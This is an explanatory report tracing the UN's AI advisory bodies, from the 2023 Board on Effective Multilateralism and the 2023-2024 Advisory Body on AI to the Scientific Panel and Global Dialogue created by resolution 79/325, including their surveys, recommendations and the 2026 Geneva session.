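# UN advisory bodies on AI, from the Board on Effective Multilateralism to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

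## The 2023 Board on Effective Multilateralism and its proposals on AI

The United Nations (UN) has two standing bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025. Before that, Secretary-General António Guterres had convened two temporary groups of advisers. The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Board) published a report on global governance in April 2023 that included a few paragraphs on AI. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) dealt only with AI and worked from October 2023 to September 2024.

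There is good evidence that the specialist Advisory Body led to the permanent institutions, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but little evidence that the Board's general report led to the Advisory Body. All four look like a single line of development when listed by date.

### What the UN can do about AI

The UN has 193 member states, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Secretary-General, who heads the organization's staff, can invite experts to advise him, set them a question and publish their answer without asking governments for a vote, but he cannot found a permanent UN institution on his own. In the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a wide-ranging reform plan, Guterres acknowledged that decisions about the UN's intergovernmental organs and other bodies "are for Member States". On a subject such as AI, member states in practice make these decisions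 through a General Assembly resolution. The United Nations makes the same distinction in its official answers to questions about the Panel, which describe the Advisory Body as a temporary group that advised the Secretary-General and the Panel as a standing mechanism that the Assembly established.

UN advisory bodies can only make recommendations. General Assembly resolutions carry political weight but do not legally require governments to regulate AI, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has regulatory power. Governments take on international legal obligations about AI mainly by joining treaties. The fifteen-member Security Council can bind all states on threats to peace, but it did not debate AI until July 2023.

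### The Board and its report

The Board grew out of a 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, in which member states asked Guterres how the organization should respond to current and future challenges. He answered in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, which covered subjects from vaccines to outer space and included little on AI. In it, he proposed a Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" in line with shared global values. Member states adopted the Compact in September 2024.

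In the same plan, Guterres promised to ask a group led by former heads of state or government where global governance most needed improvement. A Summit of the Future would then take up the group's findings. He first aimed to hold the summit in 2023, but it took place a year later.

Guterres announced the Board in March 2022, according to United Nations University. In its press release, *Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism*, the UN named twelve members and said that their recommendations would be non-binding. The co-chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, former prime minister of Sweden. The others included a former president of the African Development Bank, a development economist, a Nepali climate activist and the head of a Chinese foreign-policy institute. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer on technology and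 society, was the only member whose published biography focused on digital matters. Guterres had chosen the members for their knowledge of international institutions rather than of AI.

United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research served as the Board's secretariat. According to the university's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), the centre also carried out the research and drafted the Board's report.

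The Board delivered that report on 18 April 2023. Johnson Sirleaf told UN News, in *UN advisory board charts fresh path to better global governance*, that it came out of a year of contact with hundreds of networks and organizations. The Board arranged its recommendations under six "shifts":

- trust in multilateralism, through inclusion and accountability
- balance with nature, and clean energy for all
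- sustainable global finance
- digital and data governance
- peace and prevention
- governance of current and emerging cross-border risks

AI comes up chiefly under the sixth shift, next to pandemics, biological weapons and organized crime.

### What the Board proposed on AI

The AI passage in the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism's *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023) takes up little more than a page. It opens by warning that the unregulated growth of transformative AI poses "massive – even existential – risks". The Board then went straight on to governance, without arguing for this claim or describing how such a catastrophe might happen.

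The Board observed that national and regional initiatives on AI were multiplying, and it found five faults in them. Standards and approaches differed seriously from region to region. Low- and middle-income countries had no meaningful part in the work, which could widen the technological gap between them and richer states. Progress was slow, and the international system had fallen far behind the private sector. AI has both civilian and military uses, so states and non-state groups could misuse it. Officials often discussed AI's value for development and climate policy without considering its implications for peace and security. The point about military use is more about the technology than its governance, but it explains why two of the three proposals that follow concern weapons.

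The Board's first proposal was that the Summit of the Future agree on a timeline for a "global architecture" for the design, development and use of AI, with common standards and approaches. It suggested that governments, companies and civil society hold a series of dialogues under UN auspices. Participants would start from existing technical standards and recently adopted global norms on AI ethics, and add further standards for safety and responsible practice. A new scientific advisory board to the Secretary-General could report regularly on how the technology was changing.

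This was a modest request, because the Board asked states to agree on a schedule without proposing any dates. It did not choose between a treaty, an institution and a body of technical standards, and its closest description of the result was "a set of definitions and standards for identifying and mitigating global AI risks". It also suggested a fund to encourage research and preparedness on existential risks from ungoverned AI, but did not name a sum, a donor or a manager. The fund is the most unusual item on the page, because it would have put UN backing behind research on a danger that diplomats seldom discussed at the time.

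The second proposal concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Board accepted that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that states broadly agreed on the need for human control. But formal rules had stalled, partly because of deadlock in the forum responsible, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can hold up the rest. The Board proposed that the Summit could set a deadline for draft rules in that forum, and that the General Assembly would take over if negotiators missed it. The Assembly can adopt a text by majority, although states that reject the text remain legally free to ignore it.

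In its third proposal, the Board asked member states to consider a global ban on nuclear launches not under human control, building on commitments some of them had already made. Elsewhere in the report, under the shift on peace, it asked the Summit to adopt a definition of collective security that acknowledged the risks of AI and cyberweapons.

### The proposed Digitalization Commission

Under its fourth shift, on digital and data governance, the Board proposed a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization to host the dialogues on AI. It argued that no single forum set the agenda for digital governance or coordinated the work, and that governments lacked an objective assessment of the benefits and harms. The Board's precedent was the Commission on the Status of Women, which has developed norms and done preparatory work for treaties since the UN's early years.

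The Digitalization Commission might have four tasks:

- addressing human rights in the digital age
- data governance
- inclusive and sustainable digitalization, including internet access for everyone
- a "knowledge function", which would lead to regular and comprehensive assessment reports

The reports would cover the state of scientific, technical and socioeconomic knowledge about digital development, how to define and measure digital harms, and options for fair and safe participation. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The Board wrote that a climate movement would be inconceivable without IPCC reports and that nobody did similar work on data and digital technology. The scientific advisory board's reports on AI would feed into this fourth task, so AI would have been one subject among many.

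The new Commission was to be open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The Board thought existing forums failed because either civil society worked on digital rights without the authority to put them into effect, or states had the authority but lagged behind the technology. The Commission would build on the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, and might absorb it. A task force would write the Commission's terms of reference by 2025, in time for that year's forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, a long-running UN process on digital development.

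The Board insisted that it did not want to add an institution to "an already cluttered landscape", which is hard to reconcile with its proposal for a commission with four mandates and its own series of reports. The Board left the task force to settle the difficult question of how much decision-making power each group of members would have.

In his policy brief on the Compact, part of the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2023) series, Guterres agreed that digital policy discussions were fragmented and irregular. He cited the Commission as the Board's answer, but suggested that the Summit instead approve an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which would review progress but not negotiate outcomes.

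### Whether the Advisory Body descends from the Board

Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence six months after the Board reported. In the opening note of *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body's members trace the first proposal for their group to the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of 2020, which preceded the Board's report.

The UN's plan for an AI advisory body predates the Board. Guterres issued the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* on 11 June 2020, almost two years before he announced the Board, to follow up the work of a digital cooperation panel he had set up in 2018. The United Nations' *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the Roadmap's AI section, includes a plan to create a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation. ITU, the UN's telecommunications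 agency, records that the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy was coordinating the work to set up the body, as follow-up to the Roadmap.

The policy brief on the Compact is the document most likely to show the Board's influence. It is dated 25 April 2023, one week after the Board reported, and Guterres cited the Board in it often, including its ideas on data governance, its warning about fragmented rules and its point about the digital expertise of judges. On AI, he asked member states to consider the fund for research on existential risks and named the Board as the source. The next item in the same list is a high-level advisory body for AI, which he did not credit to anyone.

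The document gives credit often elsewhere, so its absence here is significant, and the proposed membership points to an older source. Guterres suggested experts from member states, UN entities, industry, academic institutions and civil society groups. CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, a news item on the plan in the 2020 Roadmap, lists the same five groups in the same order.

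One phrase in the brief could suggest that the idea for the advisory body came from the Board. Guterres placed the body "within the framework of the Global Data Compact", and a Global Data Compact, a separate agreement on data, was one of the Board's proposals. He probably meant the "Global Digital Compact", since he later describes the body as part of the arrangements for carrying out that agreement. Even if he did mean the Data Compact, the Board would have proposed only the framework for the advisory body, not the body itself.

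Three months later, on 18 July, Guterres (2023) announced in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* that he was convening the AI group. He did not mention the Board. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity on AI, then called the group a first step. Two of his other points match the Board's proposals. He wanted a treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons without human control, and he urged states never to withdraw human control from nuclear weapons. These similarities do not show that the Board influenced him. He may even have influenced the Board, since it had cited his calls for action on AI-driven weapons in support of its proposed ban on nuclear launches without human control.

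The Board's former secretariat tried to connect the Board's work to the Advisory Body. After the Board's report came out, United Nations University ran a project to promote its recommendations. As part of that project, *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, September 2023) expanded the Board's paragraph on AI into a full paper, with help from a workshop of more than 30 academics and UN specialists. Guterres had announced the Advisory Body by then, but it had not yet met. The paper sets out four decisions for the Advisory Body's members: how to keep policymaking agile, how to involve non-governmental groups, how to make different rules work together and how wide a scope to adopt. This is good evidence that people close to the Board wanted the Advisory Body to use the Board's work, but it doesn't show whether the Advisory Body did.

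The Panel and the Dialogue also somewhat resemble the Board's proposals for regular scientific assessments and UN-led talks that include companies and civil society. However, the United Nations describes the Panel as building on the Compact and the Advisory Body's recommendations, without mentioning the Board. The IPCC model does not establish a link either, because the comparison was common in 2023. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues noted that companies and academics were then suggesting IPCC-style assessments, and Guterres told the Security Council that some member states had the IPCC in mind.

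Guterres proposed both the Board and the Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, and he intended both for the Summit of the Future. The Board's report was therefore one contribution to the meeting at which states adopted the Compact, but he had proposed the Compact before the Board existed.

Some of the confusion comes from the names. The Board is usually abbreviated as HLAB, while the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a policy research organization, calls the Advisory Body "HLAB-AI" in *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. The institute had earlier headlined its report on the launch *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*. Guterres told the Security Council that he was convening a "High-Level Advisory Board for Artificial Intelligence", and he also has a separate Scientific Advisory Board.

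## The 2023–2024 Advisory Body on AI and its seven recommendations

Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, more than three years after he first proposed one in his Roadmap, and gave it 12 months. According to the UN, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations. Governments could nominate candidates, and others could answer a public call. The members worked in government, companies, universities and civil society, but served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalization and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. A small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy supported the group, with money from donors.

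Guterres asked for two reports. The first was to set out options for governing AI internationally. The second could include detailed recommendations on a new international AI agency, so that question was within the body's remit from the start.

The members published their interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after they began. In it, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence argued that a few companies in a few countries controlled AI, while much of the global South had no part in discussions about its rules. It proposed that AI governance should:

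- include everyone
- serve the public interest
- develop in step with data governance
- involve all countries and multi-stakeholder cooperation
- rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's 17 development goals for 2030

The members also listed seven functions for international institutions, from the "softest", regular scientific assessment, to the "hardest", enforcing compliance with binding rules. The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) invited comments on the report until 31 March 2024.

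The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed on 19 September 2024, three days before member states adopted the Compact. The Advisory Body described it as a "majority consensus", which meant that members broadly agreed with the text but could disagree with individual recommendations and still be listed as members. The report has no annex of dissenting opinions and no record of votes, so readers cannot tell who opposed what, or whether anyone wanted an agency.

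### Consultations and surveys

Between March and May 2024 the members held 18 "deep dives", expert discussions on subjects such as education, children, health and open-source AI, with more than 500 participants. (An annex lists 19 sessions.) They also received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organizations and 100 individuals. The members summarized the results with phrases such as "many stakeholders" and rarely gave numbers.

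The two surveys are more precise. In May 2024 the technology envoy's office asked experts how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. It received 348 responses from 68 countries. Overall, 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned. Most expected AI to speed up, with 74% predicting faster technical change and 89% faster adoption. The office also asked about 14 kinds of harm, and six of them worried about two-thirds of respondents or more:

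| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalized communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |

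Fewer than half were as concerned about unintended actions by autonomous AI systems, including loss of human control, or about unintended interactions between AI systems.

Concern differed by region and gender. On a five-point scale of overall concern, African respondents averaged 4.26 and those from Asia and the Pacific averaged 3.79. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, and the gap was widest for human rights violations. The 127 respondents who reported expertise in training or developing AI averaged 3.95, close to the 4.00 average for everyone else.

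The sample was not random, though the Advisory Body called it strong and globally balanced. The envoy's office drew up the invitation list from its own contacts and those of the members, including people who had attended the deep dives, and then added experts whom early respondents recommended. Half of the respondents came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States and Canada, and only 13 came from Eastern Europe. The survey is good evidence of what worried experts within the UN's reach and where they disagreed, but not of what share of all AI experts held a view or how likely any of these harms was. The 18-month limit also meant that someone who feared a catastrophe in ten years could honestly answer "not concerned".

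The second survey, in August 2024, covered opportunities. The office invited over 1,000 people and 121 replied. About seven in ten expected AI to have a major positive effect on science in richer countries within three years, but only 28% expected this in poorer countries. For progress on the SDGs, the figures were 46% and 21%. The office asked only about benefits, so the results can't be used to judge whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. The survey closed less than a month before the final report came out, which left little time for it to influence the recommendations.

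### The three gaps

The Advisory Body found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. Its evidence for the first was a count of which UN member states had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
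- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a ministers' statement from the G7 group of rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from an AI safety summit in Britain (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement, from the next summit (2024)

Seven countries had joined all seven, 68 had joined between one and six, and 118 had joined none. In its press release for the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body (2024) described the 118 as "missing entirely".

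The seven countries that joined every initiative are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Since one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, no other country could have joined them all, so the figure of seven is not very informative. The figure of 118 countries that joined none is more informative, because the absences follow a clear regional pattern. They include 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group.

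The count of 118 countries still depends on the sample. The Advisory Body chose "prominent" initiatives that crossed regions, without giving a more exact rule. It left out UN texts: a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted the first resolution unanimously, so including it would have reduced the count to about zero. The sample also excludes regional work, such as the African Union's, and has no initiative led by China. A state did not count as a participant just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. The Advisory Body's members acknowledged that the seven initiatives were not always comparable and that some were open to new supporters. The count therefore shows that most developing countries had no part in the best-known cross-regional initiatives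 outside the UN, but not that they lacked AI policies or that the signatories had much influence on the texts.

The members feared that uncoordinated initiatives would split the world into incompatible sets of rules. They found the same problem inside the UN, where each agency worked within its own field and nobody had an overall strategy. Drawing on a UN survey of its own agencies, they listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding.

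The implementation gap was between promises and results. The members wanted more follow-up to hold governments and companies to their commitments. They also pointed out that many countries lacked the skilled people, data and computing power to use AI well. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, but this is only a rough indicator because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

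### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body's first recommendation was to create an independent scientific panel of 30 to 50 volunteers for an initial three to five years. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agreed and where they needed more research. It would also produce quarterly digests on how AI could help achieve the SDGs, and extra reports when new risks emerged. It would mainly bring together existing research. The Advisory Body took inspiration from the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, but advised against copying either directly.

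The members also proposed a policy dialogue twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings. Governments, companies and civil society would compare good practice, work towards compatible rules and discuss the scientific panel's reports. Participants could also voluntarily share serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of state agencies. The members considered global governance of every aspect of AI impossible and undesirable because states' interests differ so much.

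The third proposal, an AI standards exchange, responded to a rapid increase in technical standards. The main international standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, yet common terms such as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed definitions. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps, but the UN would not write more standards itself.

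Three recommendations were about sharing AI's benefits. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres, ideally one or two in each region, to train officials and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power and data. It would also offer online courses, fellowships and "sandboxes", which are controlled settings for testing AI systems.

A global fund for AI would pay for shared computing, datasets, testing tools and models for countries that could not otherwise get them. It would accept money and donated services from governments and companies, under independent management. The Advisory Body roughly estimated the cost at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. The fund was meant to give every country a minimum level of access. The members thought it unrealistic to promise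 computing power that even the richest companies struggled to buy.

The sixth recommendation was to create a global framework for AI training data. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law would start a process to produce common definitions, standards on where data comes from and how developers use it, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. The framework would also support data trusts, in which trustees control access to a group's data on terms the group has set. It would not create new legal rights over data, and its results need not be binding.

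Finally, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other bodies, keep in touch with companies and civil society, and advise the Secretary-General. It would borrow some staff from UN agencies and focus on civilian uses of AI. In a video message for the report's launch, Guterres fully supported all seven recommendations and urged member states to "be bold". Member states later took up some of them and changed others.

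### Why the members did not propose an AI agency

The members considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. In their consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organization. Commenters on the interim report added that states would need to agree on treaty obligations before an institution could enforce them. The members also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically do within a year.

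The Advisory Body compared AI with several fields that already have international institutions. The best-known parallel is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully in return for guarantees that they will not make weapons. Its inspections work partly because nuclear technology depends on specific materials, many of them under state control, and because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The Advisory Body did not expect AI weapons to be expensive or hard to hide. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was a better model for pooling money, talent and equipment, although AI research would need to be more spread out. The UN's aviation and shipping agencies set rules that national regulators apply, but civilian planes and ships are easier to separate from military ones than civilian AI is from military AI.

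The financial examples are harder to reconcile with the argument that treaties must come first. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another's performance, and countries that fall short suffer damage to their reputation. This suggests that states could start monitoring one another's handling of AI without a treaty, even if formal enforcement had to wait for one.

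The members left open a later move to what they called "harder functions". These included monitoring, verification, enforcement, remedies for harm and emergency responses. An agency might also investigate incidents and watch for AI systems that threatened international peace. They thought the case would become stronger if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, and they suggested three possible thresholds:

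- the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said did not exist in the AI systems of 2024

The members recognized that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to appear, so they wanted experts to watch for one. The scientific panel could commission research on such threats, and participants in the policy dialogue could share information about incidents. But the members did not define the thresholds in measurable terms or make anyone responsible for declaring that AI had crossed one. Member states would decide whether to act.

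### Criticisms and the Advisory Body's answers

Some people consulted thought the UN needed to go further and asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body responded with its case against an agency. That case is reasonable about what governments would accept in 2024, but weaker on severe risks. The members chose to concentrate on near-term risks and opportunities, and mentioned extinction only as a fear that some people had expressed to them. Their plan for extreme risks therefore depended on governments acting quickly once the evidence appeared.

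Others doubted that the UN could manage even a more modest role. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, David Kaye (2024), a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, called the interim report's aims a "heavy lift" for an organization with divided political bodies and underfunded institutions. He also noted that Western governments had long resisted demands to share resources. The final proposals for a small office with borrowed staff and a fund open to private donors partly meet this objection, but the members had no funding commitments for the fund.

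Duplication was another risk, since the OECD and others already worked on AI policy, and Britain had commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. Guterres had told the members to avoid overlap. They said the panel should build on such work and the AI office should connect existing efforts, but they still proposed six new structures and a data framework.

Kaye also questioned why compatible rules would help if the basic problem was concentrated power. He thought that separate national rules might suit countries better, and that compatibility might mainly benefit multinational companies. The members replied in the final report that small firms in developing countries also faced higher costs when standards conflicted. They offered his suggestion of using competition law against concentrated power as a workshop topic, but otherwise left it to national and regional authorities.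 He had been surprised that the interim report never mentioned the UN's human rights office, and the final report gives that office a role in several proposals.

Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, criticized the final report in an article that Asia Times republished. She welcomed it as a small step forward, but worried that members from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI might favour commercial interests. Members had to serve in a personal capacity, but this only partly answers her concern because it does not remove their financial interests. Assaad also disputed the report's statement that nobody understands all of AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs, arguing that engineers understand many AI systems well. That is true of simpler systems, but the members explained elsewhere that many models remain opaque even to leading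 experts. Her complaint that they endorsed the marketing term "hallucinations" is weaker, as they put the word in quotation marks and preferred "confabulations". Her criticism that the report lacked detail on particular uses of AI is stronger. The members had held deep dives on health, education and agriculture, but most of their recommendations were for general institutions that would work out the details later.

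## What member states adopted, and how the Global Dialogue works

Member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Advisory Body's final report had come out only three days earlier, too late to shape a text that governments had already negotiated. Negotiators could have drawn on the interim report, which had mentioned regular scientific assessment, and on the consultations of early 2024. Guterres gave a similar account in his speech to the Dialogue's first session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He credited the Advisory Body with calling in 2023 for the world to govern AI together, and the Compact with providing the mandate in 2024.

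In the Compact, states decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on its governance, both within the UN. At the same session, Zambia's ambassador, speaking for a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, cited the Compact's further aims of closing AI divides between and within countries and developing voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. Governments left the rules of the two new bodies to a separate negotiation in 2025.

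The final report could have influenced that second negotiation. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, describes the outcome as based on the Advisory Body's recommendations, and some details are consistent with this. For example, the Panel has 40 members, and the Advisory Body suggested 30 to 50. But the outcome's formal basis is the Compact. In the preamble to resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), member states recalled the Compact and five other resolutions but did not mention the Advisory Body.

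### Negotiating resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation as co-facilitators. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, they issued an outline on 28 February 2025, a first draft on 19 March and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. Governments did most of the work in private. Rahimi-Midani reports that they invited companies, academics and civil society only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time.

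The limit to non-military AI expanded over the last three revisions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*. In the second revision, it appeared only in a description of the Compact, whose commitments applied "in the non-military domain". In the third, the co-facilitators applied it to the resolution itself. In the fourth, they extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and member states kept that wording.

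The Panel therefore has no mandate to assess military AI, and the Dialogue has none to discuss it. This excludes states' use of AI in armed conflict, one of the main worries in the Advisory Body's survey of experts, and leaves the Board's ideas on autonomous weapons and nuclear launches to other forums. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised the question of how the two bodies would treat technology with both civilian and military uses, which the resolution does not address.

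Negotiators also disagreed about what the Dialogue should lead to:

| Text | What would follow the first two Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June 2025 | A "substantive chapter" on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Negotiations between governments on a declaration of "common understandings" |
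| Final text, 26 August | Consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings", as an input to the review |

CADE reports that the proposal for a separate resolution was contentious, and considers the move from negotiations to consultations the biggest change between the fourth revision and the final text. Governments could have endorsed a declaration, and others could have held them to it. Common understandings might also be written down, but nobody has to publish them as a formal agreement.

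Developing countries gained more from the changes to the Dialogue's themes. The second revision had six, one of which was simply "capacity gaps". In the third, the co-facilitators expanded that theme to include access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries, and added a seventh theme on open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. No government objected strongly enough to force a vote, so none had to record its support.

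### What became of the seven recommendations

Member states created the two bodies that the Advisory Body had listed first. The other five recommendations have fared less well:

| Recommendation | Outcome | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted | The Panel presented its first report in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Adopted in a weaker form | The Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice |
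| AI standards exchange | Not in resolution 79/325 | The Dialogue can discuss whether different approaches to governance are compatible |
| Capacity development network | In preparation | Over 20 states had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| Global fund for AI | Not yet created | Still a proposal in November 2026 |
| Framework for AI training data | Not in resolution 79/325 | The Dialogue can discuss open data |
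| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Partly carried out through a broader office | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports the Panel and the Dialogue |

The standards exchange and the data framework could still go ahead elsewhere in the UN, since neither depends on the Dialogue. The technology office supports the other bodies much as the Advisory Body wanted, but it deals with digital technology in general.

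Progress on the fund has been slow. Guterres sent the Assembly a report on financing options in 2025. In July 2026 he told the Geneva session that he would "shortly" submit recommendations for a fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power. On 23 November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal. Guterres also said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before. The Advisory Body's highest estimate for its fund is about 0.2% of that, so the obstacle is probably political will more than the amount of money needed. Chatham House cited US cuts to UN funding as one barrier.

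The capacity network is further along, although nominating a centre does not give anyone training or computing power. The UN already has many separate projects to connect. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day in Geneva, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN entities, and only 87 of those initiatives involved more than one entity. The 623 initiatives produced mostly tools and research, and much less training. At the session, UN agencies launched a web page that lists their training and fellowships in one place.

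### How the Dialogue works

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics. Governments and other participants then meet for up to two days alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The programme must include thematic discussions, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and a plenary open to all stakeholders with a segment for ministers and other senior officials. Afterwards the co-chairs write a summary of what they heard. Governments do not negotiate it line by line, so it does not commit anyone.

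The UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- compatibility between approaches to AI governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The resolution does not include the Advisory Body's proposal for voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents. A government could describe an incident as one of the "lessons learned" that participants are meant to exchange, but there is no procedure for reporting incidents or following them up.

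The Assembly gave neither body a new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. Donors' contributions must be public, a condition that first appeared in the third revision. This lets outsiders see conflicts of interest but does not prevent them. The Secretary-General's executive office, ITU, UNESCO and the technology office share the secretariat work for the Dialogue. Chatham House reported that the technology office would apparently depend on direct voluntary funding, including from technology firms, and that some experts feared for its independence.

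The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, will also run the consultations on common understandings. These will feed into the review of the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

At that review, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the terms of reference of both bodies. The second revision was firmer, stating that they "shall be reviewed". It isn't clear what happens to the Dialogue if governments decide nothing. The Assembly agreed to hold it annually and set no end date, but chose venues only for 2026 and 2027. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that participants in a July 2026 policy forum took this to mean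 that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting.

### The launch and the Geneva session

The President of the General Assembly chaired an informal meeting in New York on 25 September 2025 to launch the Dialogue. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" and gave priority to training, affordable finance and technology transfer.

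China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and objected to "overstretching" the concept of national security (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in July 2025, and expected it and the Dialogue to reinforce each other. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organization.

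The first full session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. Other totals differ. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170 countries. Some accounts refer to all 193 member states, the number entitled to attend.

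The co-chairs had consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026) add in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

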